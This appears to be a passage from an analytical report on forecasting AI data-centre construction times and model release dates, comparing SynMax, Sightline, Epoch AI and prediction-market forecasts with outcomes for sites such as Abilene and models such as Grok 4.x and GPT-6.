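A project can also be built quickly and still finish late. xAI planned for Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, but it took almost 16, an overrun of about 30 percent. Microsoft's Wisconsin site took twice as long just to open its first building, yet The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported it as early. A forecaster could therefore put Colossus 2 among the best precedents for build time but among the worse ones for keeping to a schedule.

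Sources also disagree about when construction starts. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates construction at New Carlisle from September 2024 and reports seven buildings running within seven months. Epoch AI counts from the first land clearing, in February 2024, and puts the opening of the same buildings in June 2025, 16 months later. Build times in a peer group that mixed the two definitions would not be comparable.

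### SynMax's 138 projects

The largest published comparison of build times is *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) by SynMax, a company that sells construction forecasts based on satellite images. It covers 138 American projects due to open in 2025, with a combined capacity of 9 GW, or 82 percent of what the country added that year. For each project, SynMax measured the time between land clearing, the first structure and completion. SynMax offers customers an earliest, a median and a latest opening date for each new project.

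SynMax says that for projects that break ground, the earliest and median dates are now five months sooner than before. It gives no comparable figure for the latest date, and the public report omits the build times. The baseline is also unclear, because one passage describes it as SynMax's own historical data and another as the assumptions in older planning models.

SynMax published forecasts for four individual units in *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*, and their dates show how the median forecast works. The last column gives the number of days between the latest milestone and SynMax's median opening date.

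| Unit | Latest milestone | Promised opening | SynMax's median | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMH-02-1 | First structure, 13 November 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 413 |
| DC01 | First structure, 3 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 20 April 2027 | 413 |
| CMH-02-2 | First structure, 24 March 2026 | 31 December 2027 | 11 May 2027 | 413 |
| CLT04 | Land clearing, 13 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 12 December 2027 | 639 |

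SynMax forecast exactly 413 more days for all three units that had a first structure, although one had taken 31 days to reach that stage after land clearing and another had taken 181. SynMax apparently adds the median time from past projects to the date of the latest milestone. This is about the simplest reference class forecast possible, since its only covariate is the stage of construction.

The six large sites provide a rough check on the median time of 639 days, or 21 months, from land clearing to the opening of the first building. If that median is right, about half of the sites should have opened sooner, and three did. But predictions for individual sites ranged from 13 months too late to 20 months too early, so the median is a poor guide to when any one site will open.

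The three quick sites all started in 2024 or 2025 and the three slow ones in 2022 or 2023, which fits SynMax's claim that construction has become faster. Selection may explain some of that pattern, though, because a site that started in 2025 can only be on a list of finished projects if it was quick.

Growth in the number of projects has a similar effect. Suppose half of all data centres take 12 months to build and half take 24. If developers start the same number each year, the average build time of those opening in any year is 18 months. If developers double their starts each year, two-thirds of the openings are 12-month builds and the average falls to 16 months, even though nobody is building faster. Analysts can avoid this error by grouping projects by the year they started and including the unfinished ones. SynMax's report doesn't mention doing this.

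### The dispute over 2026

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) forecast that 30 to 50 percent of the data centre capacity due in 2026 would not open that year. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) describes the same forecast as a share of projects rather than of capacity. The two shares could differ because projects vary so much in size.

Sightline based the forecast partly on what happened in 2025, when 26 percent of the expected capacity was late and developers pushed back the dates of another 10 percent of projects. It then adjusted the forecast upwards. Olivia Wang, who co-wrote the research, told Latitude Media that developers had planned the 2025 projects before the worst shortages of labour and equipment. One year is little evidence, and the upper half of Sightline's range depends on this judgement.

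The forecast is also hard to reconcile with Sightline's other figures. Sightline found only 5 GW under construction of the 16 GW due worldwide in 2026, and it put typical build times at 12 to 18 months. For 50 to 70 percent of the capacity to open on time, developers would have had to start and finish another 3 to 6 GW within ten months. Either Sightline had missed a lot of construction or its forecast was too optimistic.

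Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that Sightline missed a lot of capacity under construction. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own database of data centres. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. They also object that lists like Sightline's consist largely of big public announcements by inexperienced developers, whose projects are the most likely to slip. One company announced a 5 GW campus in Texas with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no work on the site. SemiAnalysis would never have counted that 300 MW as 2026 capacity, so it doesn't count it as late.

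This is a sound objection to the headlines, which described the delays as if they affected the whole industry, but a weaker one to Sightline's forecast, which was about capacity that developers had said would open in 2026. SemiAnalysis defends its own forecasts by noting that its total for 2026 had changed by only about 1 to 5 percent in six months, but a stable forecast can still be wrong. It also cites as correct its prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW at the end of 2026. When the article appeared in June, however, the prediction had only matched CoreWeave's own guidance.

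In April, a separate count by the analytics group SynMax found that about 40 percent of American projects due in 2026 were likely to be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all said that their sites were on schedule, but they may have meant revised schedules. SynMax warns that companies quietly move their opening dates, and it now tracks both the original and the current one.

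*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that in July another firm, Currence, also forecast delays of 30 to 50 percent. Currence's figures matched Sightline's, including the 777 projects and the 5 GW under construction, so its forecast adds no independent evidence.

### One site, several starting points

Much of the disagreement comes from where each forecaster starts counting. One example is the ten-building, 1.4 GW campus that Vantage is building for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. Tom's Hardware reports a promised delivery date in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* dates the land clearing to 1 August 2025 and the first steel to about 18 January 2026. A state filing gives 15 February 2027 as the completion date for the first building.

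| Starting point | What the forecaster adds | First building opens |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Nothing | Second half of 2026 |
| Land clearing | Sightline's typical 12 to 18 months | August 2026 to February 2027 |
| Land clearing | The 16 months that Abilene took | December 2026 |
| Land clearing | SynMax's 639 days | May 2027 |
| First steel | SynMax's 413 days | March 2027 |
| Completion date in the permit | Epoch AI's six months for fitting out | August 2027 |

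SynMax thought the first building could be ready in December 2026 at the earliest, while comparable projects suggested late 2027, according to Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article.

The building had no computing power online in July 2026, and the permit makes an opening in 2026 very unlikely. But Epoch AI's six-month gap may be too cautious. It estimates that the third and fourth buildings at Abilene, 20 kilometres away, opened about two months after the date on their permit. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says they were still offline in June, which would make the gap at least three months. With a gap of two or three months, Shackelford would open in April or May 2027, close to the forecast from land clearing.

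The starting point also determines whether the forecaster has to allow for projects that never get built. For a project known only from its announcement,

chance of opening on time = chance of breaking ground in time × chance of opening on time after breaking ground

SynMax counted nearly 600 American projects, totalling over 30 GW, that had at some point claimed a 2026 opening. By April it considered about 200 of them, totalling 10 GW, likely to open that year. With no other information, a forecaster would therefore give an announced project roughly a one in three chance of opening in 2026. That figure no longer applied to Shackelford, where steel was already up, and the forecaster only had to estimate how long the work would take.

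A percentage overrun also depends on the date from which the schedule is measured. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach a gigawatt in July 2026, and it now estimates November. That four-month delay is a 16 percent overrun if measured from land clearing (29 months instead of 25), but a 50 percent overrun if measured from the date of the forecast (12 months instead of 8). The uplifts for Hong Kong's roads likewise depended on the stage at which the estimate was made.

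### What had opened by December 2026

Epoch AI's forecasts are the easiest to score because they specify sites and months. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed five sites that would probably reach a gigawatt of total power in 2026.

| Site | Forecast | Latest estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
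| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | 760 to 890 MW | Not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 810 to 950 MW | At least 6 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |

All five forecasts were too early. If each forecast independently had a 50 percent chance of being too early, this would happen about 3 percent of the time. The errors aren't independent, because the same team made all five forecasts at once with the same methods, but they still suggest adding a few months to the next forecast from this source.

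The outcomes are uncertain as well. Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI's November estimate is based on the assumption that they progressed as fast as an earlier building. Part of the shortfall at Prometheus arose because Epoch AI stopped counting six buildings that turned out not to belong to the AI site, a change its *Changelog* dates to April 2026. Those buildings accounted for only about a sixth of the planned computing capacity, too little on their own to explain why the site had barely half a gigawatt in May.

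Epoch AI's forecast was more accurate for the first phase of the Wisconsin site, which it expected in March 2026 and Microsoft opened on 16 April. The building already looked almost finished when Epoch AI made the forecast, so less could still go wrong. Epoch AI has since moved its forecast for completion of the whole campus from September 2027 to May 2028, after Microsoft changed the design.

Forecasters cannot always safely use company statements in place of measured outcomes. In January 2026 Elon Musk called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but 3DTested reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling.

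Nobody can score the forecasts for all of 2026 until the year's openings have been counted. The evidence so far favours the pessimists, at least compared with what developers announced. The investment bank Jefferies found in June that only half of the American capacity due in 2026 was under construction, according to ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026). Because data centres take a year or more to build, very little of the rest could open by December. SynMax reported the same month, in *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), that some projects were ahead of their public dates, while developers had postponed about 4.5 GW to late 2027.

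Even a complete count might not settle the argument, because the lists differ so much. If 10 GW opens in the United States in 2026, as SynMax expected, that would be 67 percent less than the 30 GW on SynMax's list of original claims, but only 17 percent less than the 12 GW that Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute to Sightline's list for the country. Sightline's range of 30 to 50 percent would look too low judged by SynMax's list and too high judged by Sightline's. A fair test would need a list of projects and their promised dates, fixed before the year began.

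The companies' denials can be checked at two sites. OpenAI said in April that its programme was on schedule, but the third and fourth buildings at Abilene had already missed the March date on their permits, and the first building at Shackelford will almost certainly miss its promised date in 2026. According to Delfineo's summary of SynMax's findings, Abilene was the only Texas project on track. But five days after the original article, Epoch AI pushed back its Abilene dates. Satellite images can make a site look more advanced than it is.

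### Which characteristics matter

**Stage** is probably the most useful covariate. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project reasonably safe once it has at least two, and preferably three, of the following: control of the land, a definite source of power, and permits. Forecasters would need to know what share of projects with one, two or three of these open on time, but Knuhtsen and colleagues haven't published that. According to SynMax, half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead, and many of those due in late 2027 were behind that pace.

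SynMax concluded that large sites now take no longer to build than small ones, but 94 percent of the projects in its sample were large campuses, which left only about eight smaller ones for comparison. Large projects may also be less likely to reach construction. Wood Mackenzie's *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* found that 53 percent of American projects were past permitting, but that these made up only 32 percent of capacity. Size could therefore matter a great deal when forecasting from the announcement, even if it hardly matters when forecasting from land clearing.

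The evidence on the **power source** is mostly anecdotal. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, compared Abilene, where the developer Crusoe built its own gas power station, with Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses the grid. New Carlisle reached a gigawatt first, and Cleanview concluded that building a power station may not be faster. But Colossus 2, which also runs on its own gas turbines, was quicker than either. At Prometheus, Meta had finished a group of large tents for its computers by August 2026 but was still waiting for the gas plant that would power them.

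An on-site power station also needs permits and pipelines, and a problem with either can delay the project. Oracle told investors in June that its New Mexico campus would be ready for customers in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029, because the state refused a route for the gas pipeline and federal regulators then opened a full review. The effect of on-site power is also hard to separate from the effect of size, because projects that generate some or all of their own electricity tend to be larger. According to Patrizio, they make up less than a tenth of the projects on Currence's list but nearly half of its capacity.

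**The developer's record** seems an obvious covariate because Sightline and SemiAnalysis both say newcomers have the worst delays, but the examples are mixed. In New Jersey, DataOne had never built an American data centre and planned to deliver the first 50 MW to the cloud company Nebius in 4 months. It took 10 or 11, which was still fast for the industry. Crusoe was also new to large data centres, and it finished its first two buildings at Abilene in what Cleanview calls record time before falling behind on the next two. Experienced developers have delays too. QTS had announced nearly 5 GW of projects since January 2024, and about a quarter of that capacity was still under construction after the end of 2025, even though QTS had promised to open it by then. Sightline could see this because QTS publishes the status of its projects, which most developers don't.

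SynMax found that location no longer made much difference to build times, and that Meta's 11 projects as a group were slower than average, even though one was the fastest of all. It took this as evidence that construction method matters more than the company. Nobody has published a backtest like Theising's for data centres. Epoch AI's record might be large enough to test two or three covariates chosen in advance. Counting each building separately would enlarge it, but the 18 buildings at New Carlisle share an owner, a design and a power supply, so they would count for far fewer than 18 independent projects.

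### Supercomputers and chip factories

Forecasters who want older precedents could look at other expensive buildings that depend on advanced electronics. The American government's Aurora supercomputer, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, closely resembles an AI data centre. Chip factories cost a similar amount and compete for some of the same workers.

| Project | Plan announced | Planned opening | What happened |
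|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, first design | April 2015 | 2018 | Replaced by a new design |
| Aurora, second design | March 2019 | 2021 | Installed June 2023, open to researchers January 2025 |
| TSMC's first Arizona factory | May 2020 | 2024 | Mass production in late 2024 |
| Intel's first Ohio factory | January 2022 | 2025 | Postponed to 2030 or 2031 |

Aurora was late mainly because Intel had trouble making the processors. If the 2019 plan meant the end of 2021, installing the hardware took about 55 percent longer than planned, and opening the machine to researchers took more than twice as long as planned. AI developers face a milder version of this risk. When Nvidia redesigned one of its systems, Core Scientific had to redesign part of a data centre in Texas and gave this as one reason for its delays. Forecasters could not detect a late chip from images of roofs and cooling units.

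TSMC met its original target, although in 2023 it had announced a delay to 2025 because it lacked skilled workers. A forecaster who treated the 2023 announcement as the outcome would have recorded an overrun that didn't happen. Intel's factory is late largely because Intel chose to slow its spending while demand for its chips was weak.

Three projects, one of which changed its design halfway, are too few to calculate a useful uplift. The Ohio factory is still a relevant warning, because most records of build times leave out projects whose owners slowed them for lack of money. By October 2026 such delays had become a risk for AI. 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, cited a *Financial Times* report that at least 47 large American data centre projects had been late, withdrawn or refused approval that year. Anthropic might also cancel a $45 billion contract with the British company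 Nscale if Nscale couldn't finance its West Virginia site or deliver it on time.

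## How well do announced dates and past releases predict when a model will be deployed?

Satellites can photograph a data centre, but outsiders can't watch a developer train and test a model. To predict when it will be deployed, they have to rely on the developer's announced dates and how often it has released models before. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, is the most useful test case, because Musk has announced dates for several Grok models, most of which have since come out.

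### What counts as deployment

"Deployment" can mean a limited preview for chosen testers, public access for anyone who signs up or pays, or access through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. Developers often introduce these types of access weeks apart.

OpenAI released GPT-6 in stages. It began rolling out Astra, the most capable version, on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), but most people couldn't use it that day (Schoon, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'*). Business customers and Pro subscribers started to get access a day later (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI planned to extend access to all paying users and the API within a week (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and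 one founder thinks AGI is here*). The last date in the table comes from OpenAI's published list of releases, which doesn't show whether everyone got Astra or another version of GPT-6.

| Definition of deployment | Date for GPT-6 |
|---|---|
| Start of the rollout | 3 September 2026 |
| Business customers and Pro subscribers | From 4 September |
| Paying users in general and the API | By about 10 September, as planned |
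| Everyone who uses ChatGPT | From 7 October |

Someone who forecast in the spring that OpenAI would deploy GPT-6 by the end of September was therefore right by the first two definitions and wrong by the last.

The definition of deployment also affects how late a model appears to be. Musk had promised Grok 3 by the end of 2024. xAI released it to X's Premium+ subscribers on 17 February 2025, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*. That makes it 48 days late. Epoch AI's *Grok 3* gives the release date as 9 April, when xAI opened the API, which makes it 99 days late.

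Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, must define in their rules what counts as a release. Polymarket's GPT-5 market required public access, according to the rules that Struct reproduces. An open trial or a waiting list that anyone could join counted, but private access did not. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6"* required only an official announcement and commercial access for at least some users. A launch limited to a few large customers would have counted under Manifold's rules but not Polymarket's, so the two markets' probabilities are not directly comparable.

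The slips below run to the first day on which members of the public could use a model, even if they had to pay.

### Promised dates and actual releases

In July 2024, Musk wrote that Grok 3 would come out at the end of the year. It had not come out by 3 January 2025, when TMTPOST's *AI Giants Delay Release of Next-Generation Models* (2025) reported similar delays at Anthropic and Google.

His next documented promise came on 24 May 2026, when he announced that xAI had finished training a model with 1.5 trillion weights and would release it in two to three weeks, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026). xAI released it as Grok 4.5 on 8 July (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

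Later that month, Musk promised Grok 4.6 "around August 7" and Grok 4.7 "a few weeks later" (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*). Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*) and Grok 4.7 on 21 September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

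| Model | Date of promise | Promised release | Actual release | Slip, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | July 2024 | End of 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 48 |
| Grok 4.5 | 24 May 2026 | By 14 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 28 July 2026 | About 7 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 July 2026 | About 28 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 24 |
| Grok 5 | 2025 | End of 2025 | None by 5 December 2026 | At least 339 |

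The table uses three weeks for both "two to three weeks" (Grok 4.5) and "a few weeks" (Grok 4.7). Grok 4.7 was 31 days late if Musk meant two weeks, and 17 days late if he meant four.

xAI missed all five dates. But the cases came from searches of news coverage for well-known models with a promised date, and such a search finds delays more easily than promises that a company kept. It also can't find a slip for a model that had no promised date. According to *Grok 5*, an article on Musk's plans, xAI launched a trial version of Grok 4.3 on 17 April 2026 almost without announcing it. A company that announces every model on the day it comes out is never publicly late, however well or badly it keeps to its internal schedule.

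Other delays are missing because the date was never public. Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, to June 2025 and then to "fall or later", according to reports that Fortune (2025) summarised. Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so outsiders cannot confidently calculate how far Behemoth slipped.

A promise not to release a model before a certain date is much easier to keep. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a product named ChatGPT6?* records that OpenAI said on 18 October 2025 that GPT-6 would not come out that year, and it didn't. A forecaster can use such a statement to rule out the earliest dates, but it doesn't help her choose among the later ones.

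The five promises are also far from independent, because Musk made all of them about one company. They are better evidence of how optimistic he is than of when Google or Anthropic will release its next model.

### Models that have not come out yet

Grok 5 has had three target dates. R&D World described it as delayed from a planned launch at the end of 2025. *What to Expect from Grok in 2026* (2025) put the launch in the first quarter of 2026. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, gives the latest target as the end of 2026. In September, Musk was still describing two models, Grok 4.8 and Grok 4.9, that would come before Grok 5 (凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026)).

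Slow construction explains at most part of this delay. CometAPI links Grok 5 to the Colossus 2 data centre, which reached a gigawatt in June 2026, about four months late. More than five months after that, Grok 5 had still not come out.

Statisticians call a case like this right-censored. The forecaster knows that Grok 5's slip is at least 339 days but not how long it will be. The average slip is 25 days if she leaves Grok 5 out because it has no release date, and 88 days if she includes it at its minimum of 339 days.

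Dropping unreleased models makes delays look shorter because the models with the longest delays are the most likely to still be unreleased when someone compiles the list. The lists of finished data centres had the same fault.

The median slip is 24 days with or without Grok 5. The forecaster can include Grok 5 without knowing the exact length of its slip, as long as she knows it is in the upper half. If she counts the missed March 2026 target as a separate promise, the median rises to 36 days.

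The calculation is harder when some of the unreleased models are only slightly overdue. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Days since promised date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Released on that day |
| B | 20 | Still unreleased |
| C | 30 | Released on that day |
| D | 60 | Released on that day |
| E | 100 | Still unreleased |

The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Each time a developer releases a model, the forecaster multiplies the share still unreleased by

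1 − models released that day ÷ models still waiting just before

On day 10, one of five models comes out, which leaves 80 percent unreleased. Nobody knows what will happen to B after day 20, so it drops out of the count. On day 30, one of the three remaining models comes out, and the unreleased share falls to 80 × 2/3 = 53 percent. On day 60, one of two comes out, and the share falls to 27 percent. This is the first time it drops below half, so the median slip is 60 days, compared with 30 days if only the three released models are counted.

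The method assumes that an overdue model is as likely to come out as other models were when they had been overdue for as long. This is wrong if the company has quietly given up on the model. A cancelled model has no release date from which to measure a slip, so the forecaster should estimate the chance of cancellation separately. Five promises from one company, none of which it has publicly abandoned, can't provide that estimate.

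### Two simple forecasts

One way to forecast a release date is to add the developer's median past delay to the announced date. Another is to add the time between the developer's last two releases to the date of the latest one.

Suppose the forecaster makes both calculations for Grok 4.7 on 12 August 2026, when Grok 4.6 comes out. The three released models slipped by 48, 24 and 5 days, so the median slip is 24 days.

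28 August + 24 days = 21 September

xAI had released Grok 4.6 35 days after Grok 4.5.

12 August + 35 days = 16 September

The actual date was 21 September, so the first forecast was exactly right and the second was five days early. The exact match was luck, because reading "a few weeks" as two or four weeks instead of three would have moved the forecast a week earlier or later.

A third possibility is to measure each delay as a percentage of the notice given, as transport planners do. Musk gave 21 days' notice of Grok 4.5, counting to the end of his range, and the release took 45 days, an overrun of 114 percent. Grok 3 took about 30 percent longer than promised, and Grok 4.6 took 50 percent longer. The median overrun is 50 percent. Musk gave 31 days' notice of Grok 4.7, so adding 50 percent gives a forecast release date of 12 September.

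The next table adds the same forecasts for Grok 4.6, made on 28 July, when only the slips of Grok 3 and Grok 4.5 were available. The most recent interval then was the 82 days from the trial version of Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5.

| Forecast | Grok 4.6 | Error | Grok 4.7 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced date alone | 7 August | 5 days early | 28 August | 24 days early |
| Plus median slip in days | 12 September | 31 days late | 21 September | None |
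| Plus median overrun in percent | 14 August | 2 days late | 12 September | 9 days early |
| Last release plus last interval | 28 September | 47 days late | 16 September | 5 days early |
| Actual release | 12 August | | 21 September | |

The percentage overrun had the smallest average error. A good reason to prefer it is that a release promised ten days ahead has less room to slip than one promised six months ahead. But two models are too few to settle which of the four methods is best.

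These calculations leave out Grok 5, which would have made the forecasts less accurate. If Grok 5 were counted as a very long slip, the forecast based on slips measured in days would have been 43 days too late for Grok 4.6 and 12 days too late for Grok 4.7. Grok 4.6 was an improved version of an existing model, while Musk described Grok 5 as possibly surpassing every model in existence, so they arguably belong in different classes. But then Grok 3 would be the only finished case in Grok 5's class.

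In late September 2026, a forecaster could have applied both original methods to Grok 5. xAI took 40 days from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7. At that pace, Grok 4.8 would come out at the end of October, Grok 4.9 in early December and Grok 5 around 19 January 2027. Adding the median slip of 24 days to the announced target of the end of 2026 gives 24 January. The agreement isn't very reassuring, because both forecasts use the pace of smaller updates, and Grok 5 had missed its first two targets by many months.

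### Which releases to count

A forecast based on the intervals between releases depends heavily on which models count as releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Launch*) and GPT-5.6 77 days later, on 9 July. Adding another 77 days gives 24 September for the next model, but Astra came out three weeks before that. Adding the interval between GPT-5.6 and Astra would then have put the following release at the end of October. But OpenAI introduced two smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, only 19 days after Astra, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

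Whether the smaller models count depends on the question. Under Polymarket's rules for a bet on the next "frontier model", which Struct also reproduces, a model counted only if OpenAI described it as one of its most capable or as a next-generation flagship. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that description qualifies.

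Counting only whole version numbers gives a very different forecast. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (Epoch AI's *GPT-5*), 877 days apart. The same interval would have put GPT-6 at the beginning of January 2028, but OpenAI released it after only 13 months, 16 months earlier than forecast. A forecaster could have used the intervals of two or three months between releases to predict when OpenAI would have a better model, but predicting when it would use the name "GPT-6" would have meant guessing a marketing decision.

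### Why a release is unlike a bridge opening

AI developers can decide what to release and what to call it much more freely than bridge builders, who can't open a bridge until it reaches the other bank. If xAI had named its July model Grok 5 instead of Grok 4.5, Grok 5 would have been 189 days late instead of at least 339. But that model had 1.5 trillion weights, and *What to Expect from Grok in 2026* had described Grok 5 as having 6 trillion.

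The same freedom makes it hard to judge whether a company has kept its word. Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Musk promised new models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. xAI released one model in each of July, August and September. But Musk had described the August model, Grok 4.6, as the existing 1.5-trillion-weight model with better later-stage training, so it hardly counts as trained from scratch. A forecaster who only counted releases would record three promises kept, but checking how the models were trained would change at least one of those to broken.

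A developer can also meet a date by releasing a less capable model, which a record of dates alone would not show. According to Fortune, Meta might release Behemoth sooner if it limited the model's capabilities. Meta had postponed the model because its engineers were struggling to improve it substantially, so the delay was partly a decision about quality.

A developer can also limit who gets access. SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies, were already using Grok 4.5 on 28 June. If private testing counts as a release, the model was 14 days late instead of 24. The trial version of Grok 4.3 was available only to subscribers paying $300 a month. Excluding it would have lengthened the 82-day interval in the forecast for Grok 4.6 and made the forecast even less accurate.

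Safety tests can delay a model that is otherwise ready. According to Horne, Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as "Critical". An AI-generated timeline on Polymarket repeats rumours that OpenAI planned to release Astra in August and suspended the launch for cybersecurity testing. The timeline is weak evidence for the planned date, but a pause for testing would fit Astra's rating.

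The developer mostly decides for itself when to deploy a model. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American government's review of Astra before its release was voluntary and did not amount to permission, and that Europe had no check before release. Forecasters of model releases have no equivalent to permits, which are one of the best public signs of when a data centre will open.

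Competition can also move a release date forward. According to the background notes to Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?*, OpenAI had planned GPT-5.2 for late December 2025 but released it on 11 December in response to competitors. Bridges sometimes open early too, but not because of competition. Because AI companies respond to their rivals' releases, their release dates are not independent.

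Outsiders often can't tell why a model is delayed. In January 2025, TMTPOST reported suggestions that Grok 3 was late because xAI had a small team, or because training ever larger models was producing smaller gains. When Grok 3 came out the following month, *Grok 3 Scales Up* took it as a sign that larger training runs still produced better models. A forecaster who treated the delay as evidence of a technical limit would have underestimated the next few releases.

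### What forecasters expected for GPT-5

Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus give a probability distribution for the answer to a question and can change it until the question closes. The table shows their final forecasts for GPT-5, from the questions *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) and *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024). OpenAI announced and released the model on the same day, 7 August 2025.

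| | Announcement | Public availability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 1,229 | 113 |
| Final median | 14 August 2025 | 12 August 2025 |
| Middle half of the forecast | 30 July to 12 September | 3 August to 3 September |
| Error of the median | 7 days late | 5 days late |
| Baseline score | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| Peer score | 59.2 | 47.0 |

The medians were close, but they were also slightly inconsistent. Forecasters expected the public to get GPT-5 two days before OpenAI announced it.

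These errors also make the forecasts look better than they were, because they cover only the very end of a long period. The first question had been open for more than two years. The baseline score is averaged over the life of the question, and a forecast that treats all the allowed dates as equally likely scores zero. The low positive scores mean that the forecasts were only a little better than this for most of that time. The peer score compares forecasts with those of other users. Both peer scores are well above zero, so the combined forecasts did better than a typical individual's.

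Manifold's users predicted GPT-5's release well about a month ahead. On 12 July 2025, the Manifold market *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* gave GPT-5 a 24 percent chance of coming out before August and a 75 percent chance before September. That implies a 51 percent chance of a release in August, the month it came out.

### GPT-6 and the prediction markets

GPT-6 came earlier than forecasters expected. In October 2025, Metaculus users estimated that OpenAI would release it on 9 March 2027 (exmateriae, 2025, *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?*). By November, the median had moved to 27 May 2027, with the middle half of the distribution between October 2026 and November 2027, according to a list of related questions beside *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023). OpenAI started to release GPT-6 almost nine months before that median. Only 17 people had made a forecast, and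 they had not ruled out an early release, giving a 25 percent chance to a date before late October 2026.

Prediction markets were closer. On Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 57 cents implies a probability of about 57 percent. The December figure below is from The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. Most of the later ones are from Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by June 30, 2026?* and its pages for deadlines of 15 September, 30 September and 31 December. The May figure is from Manifold. The last column is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

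| Date of forecast | GPT-6 released by | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | End of June 2026 | 49% | No | 0.24 |
| 25 April 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 31% | No | 0.10 |
| 25 April 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 57% | Yes | 0.18 |
| 25 April 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 84% | Yes | 0.03 |
| May 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 9% | No | 0.01 |
| 15 August 2026 | 15 September 2026 | 21% | Yes | 0.62 |

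The markets' average score is 0.20, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. But all six forecasts concern the same release, and choosing different dates could easily have made the average better or worse.

The worst forecast was the last one, made 19 days before the launch. The AI-generated summary on Polymarket mentions uncertainty about the name, since OpenAI had presented Astra in early August without confirming that it would be GPT-6. Traders who correctly expected Astra in September could still have bet against "GPT-6". The price also carried little information, because people had traded only about $11 of that contract in the previous day.

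News about other models also moved the prices. In the week to 25 April, the probability that GPT-6 would be released by the end of September fell by about 20 percentage points. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and traders may have concluded that GPT-6 was further away. GPT-6 came out little more than four months later.

When prediction market prices are accurate just before a launch, the reason may be a leak. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The Information reported that four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, and that such accounts were suspected of having inside knowledge. If so, prices can be good forecasts in the last few days because some traders already know the date, and that accuracy doesn't show how well anyone can predict a release months ahead.
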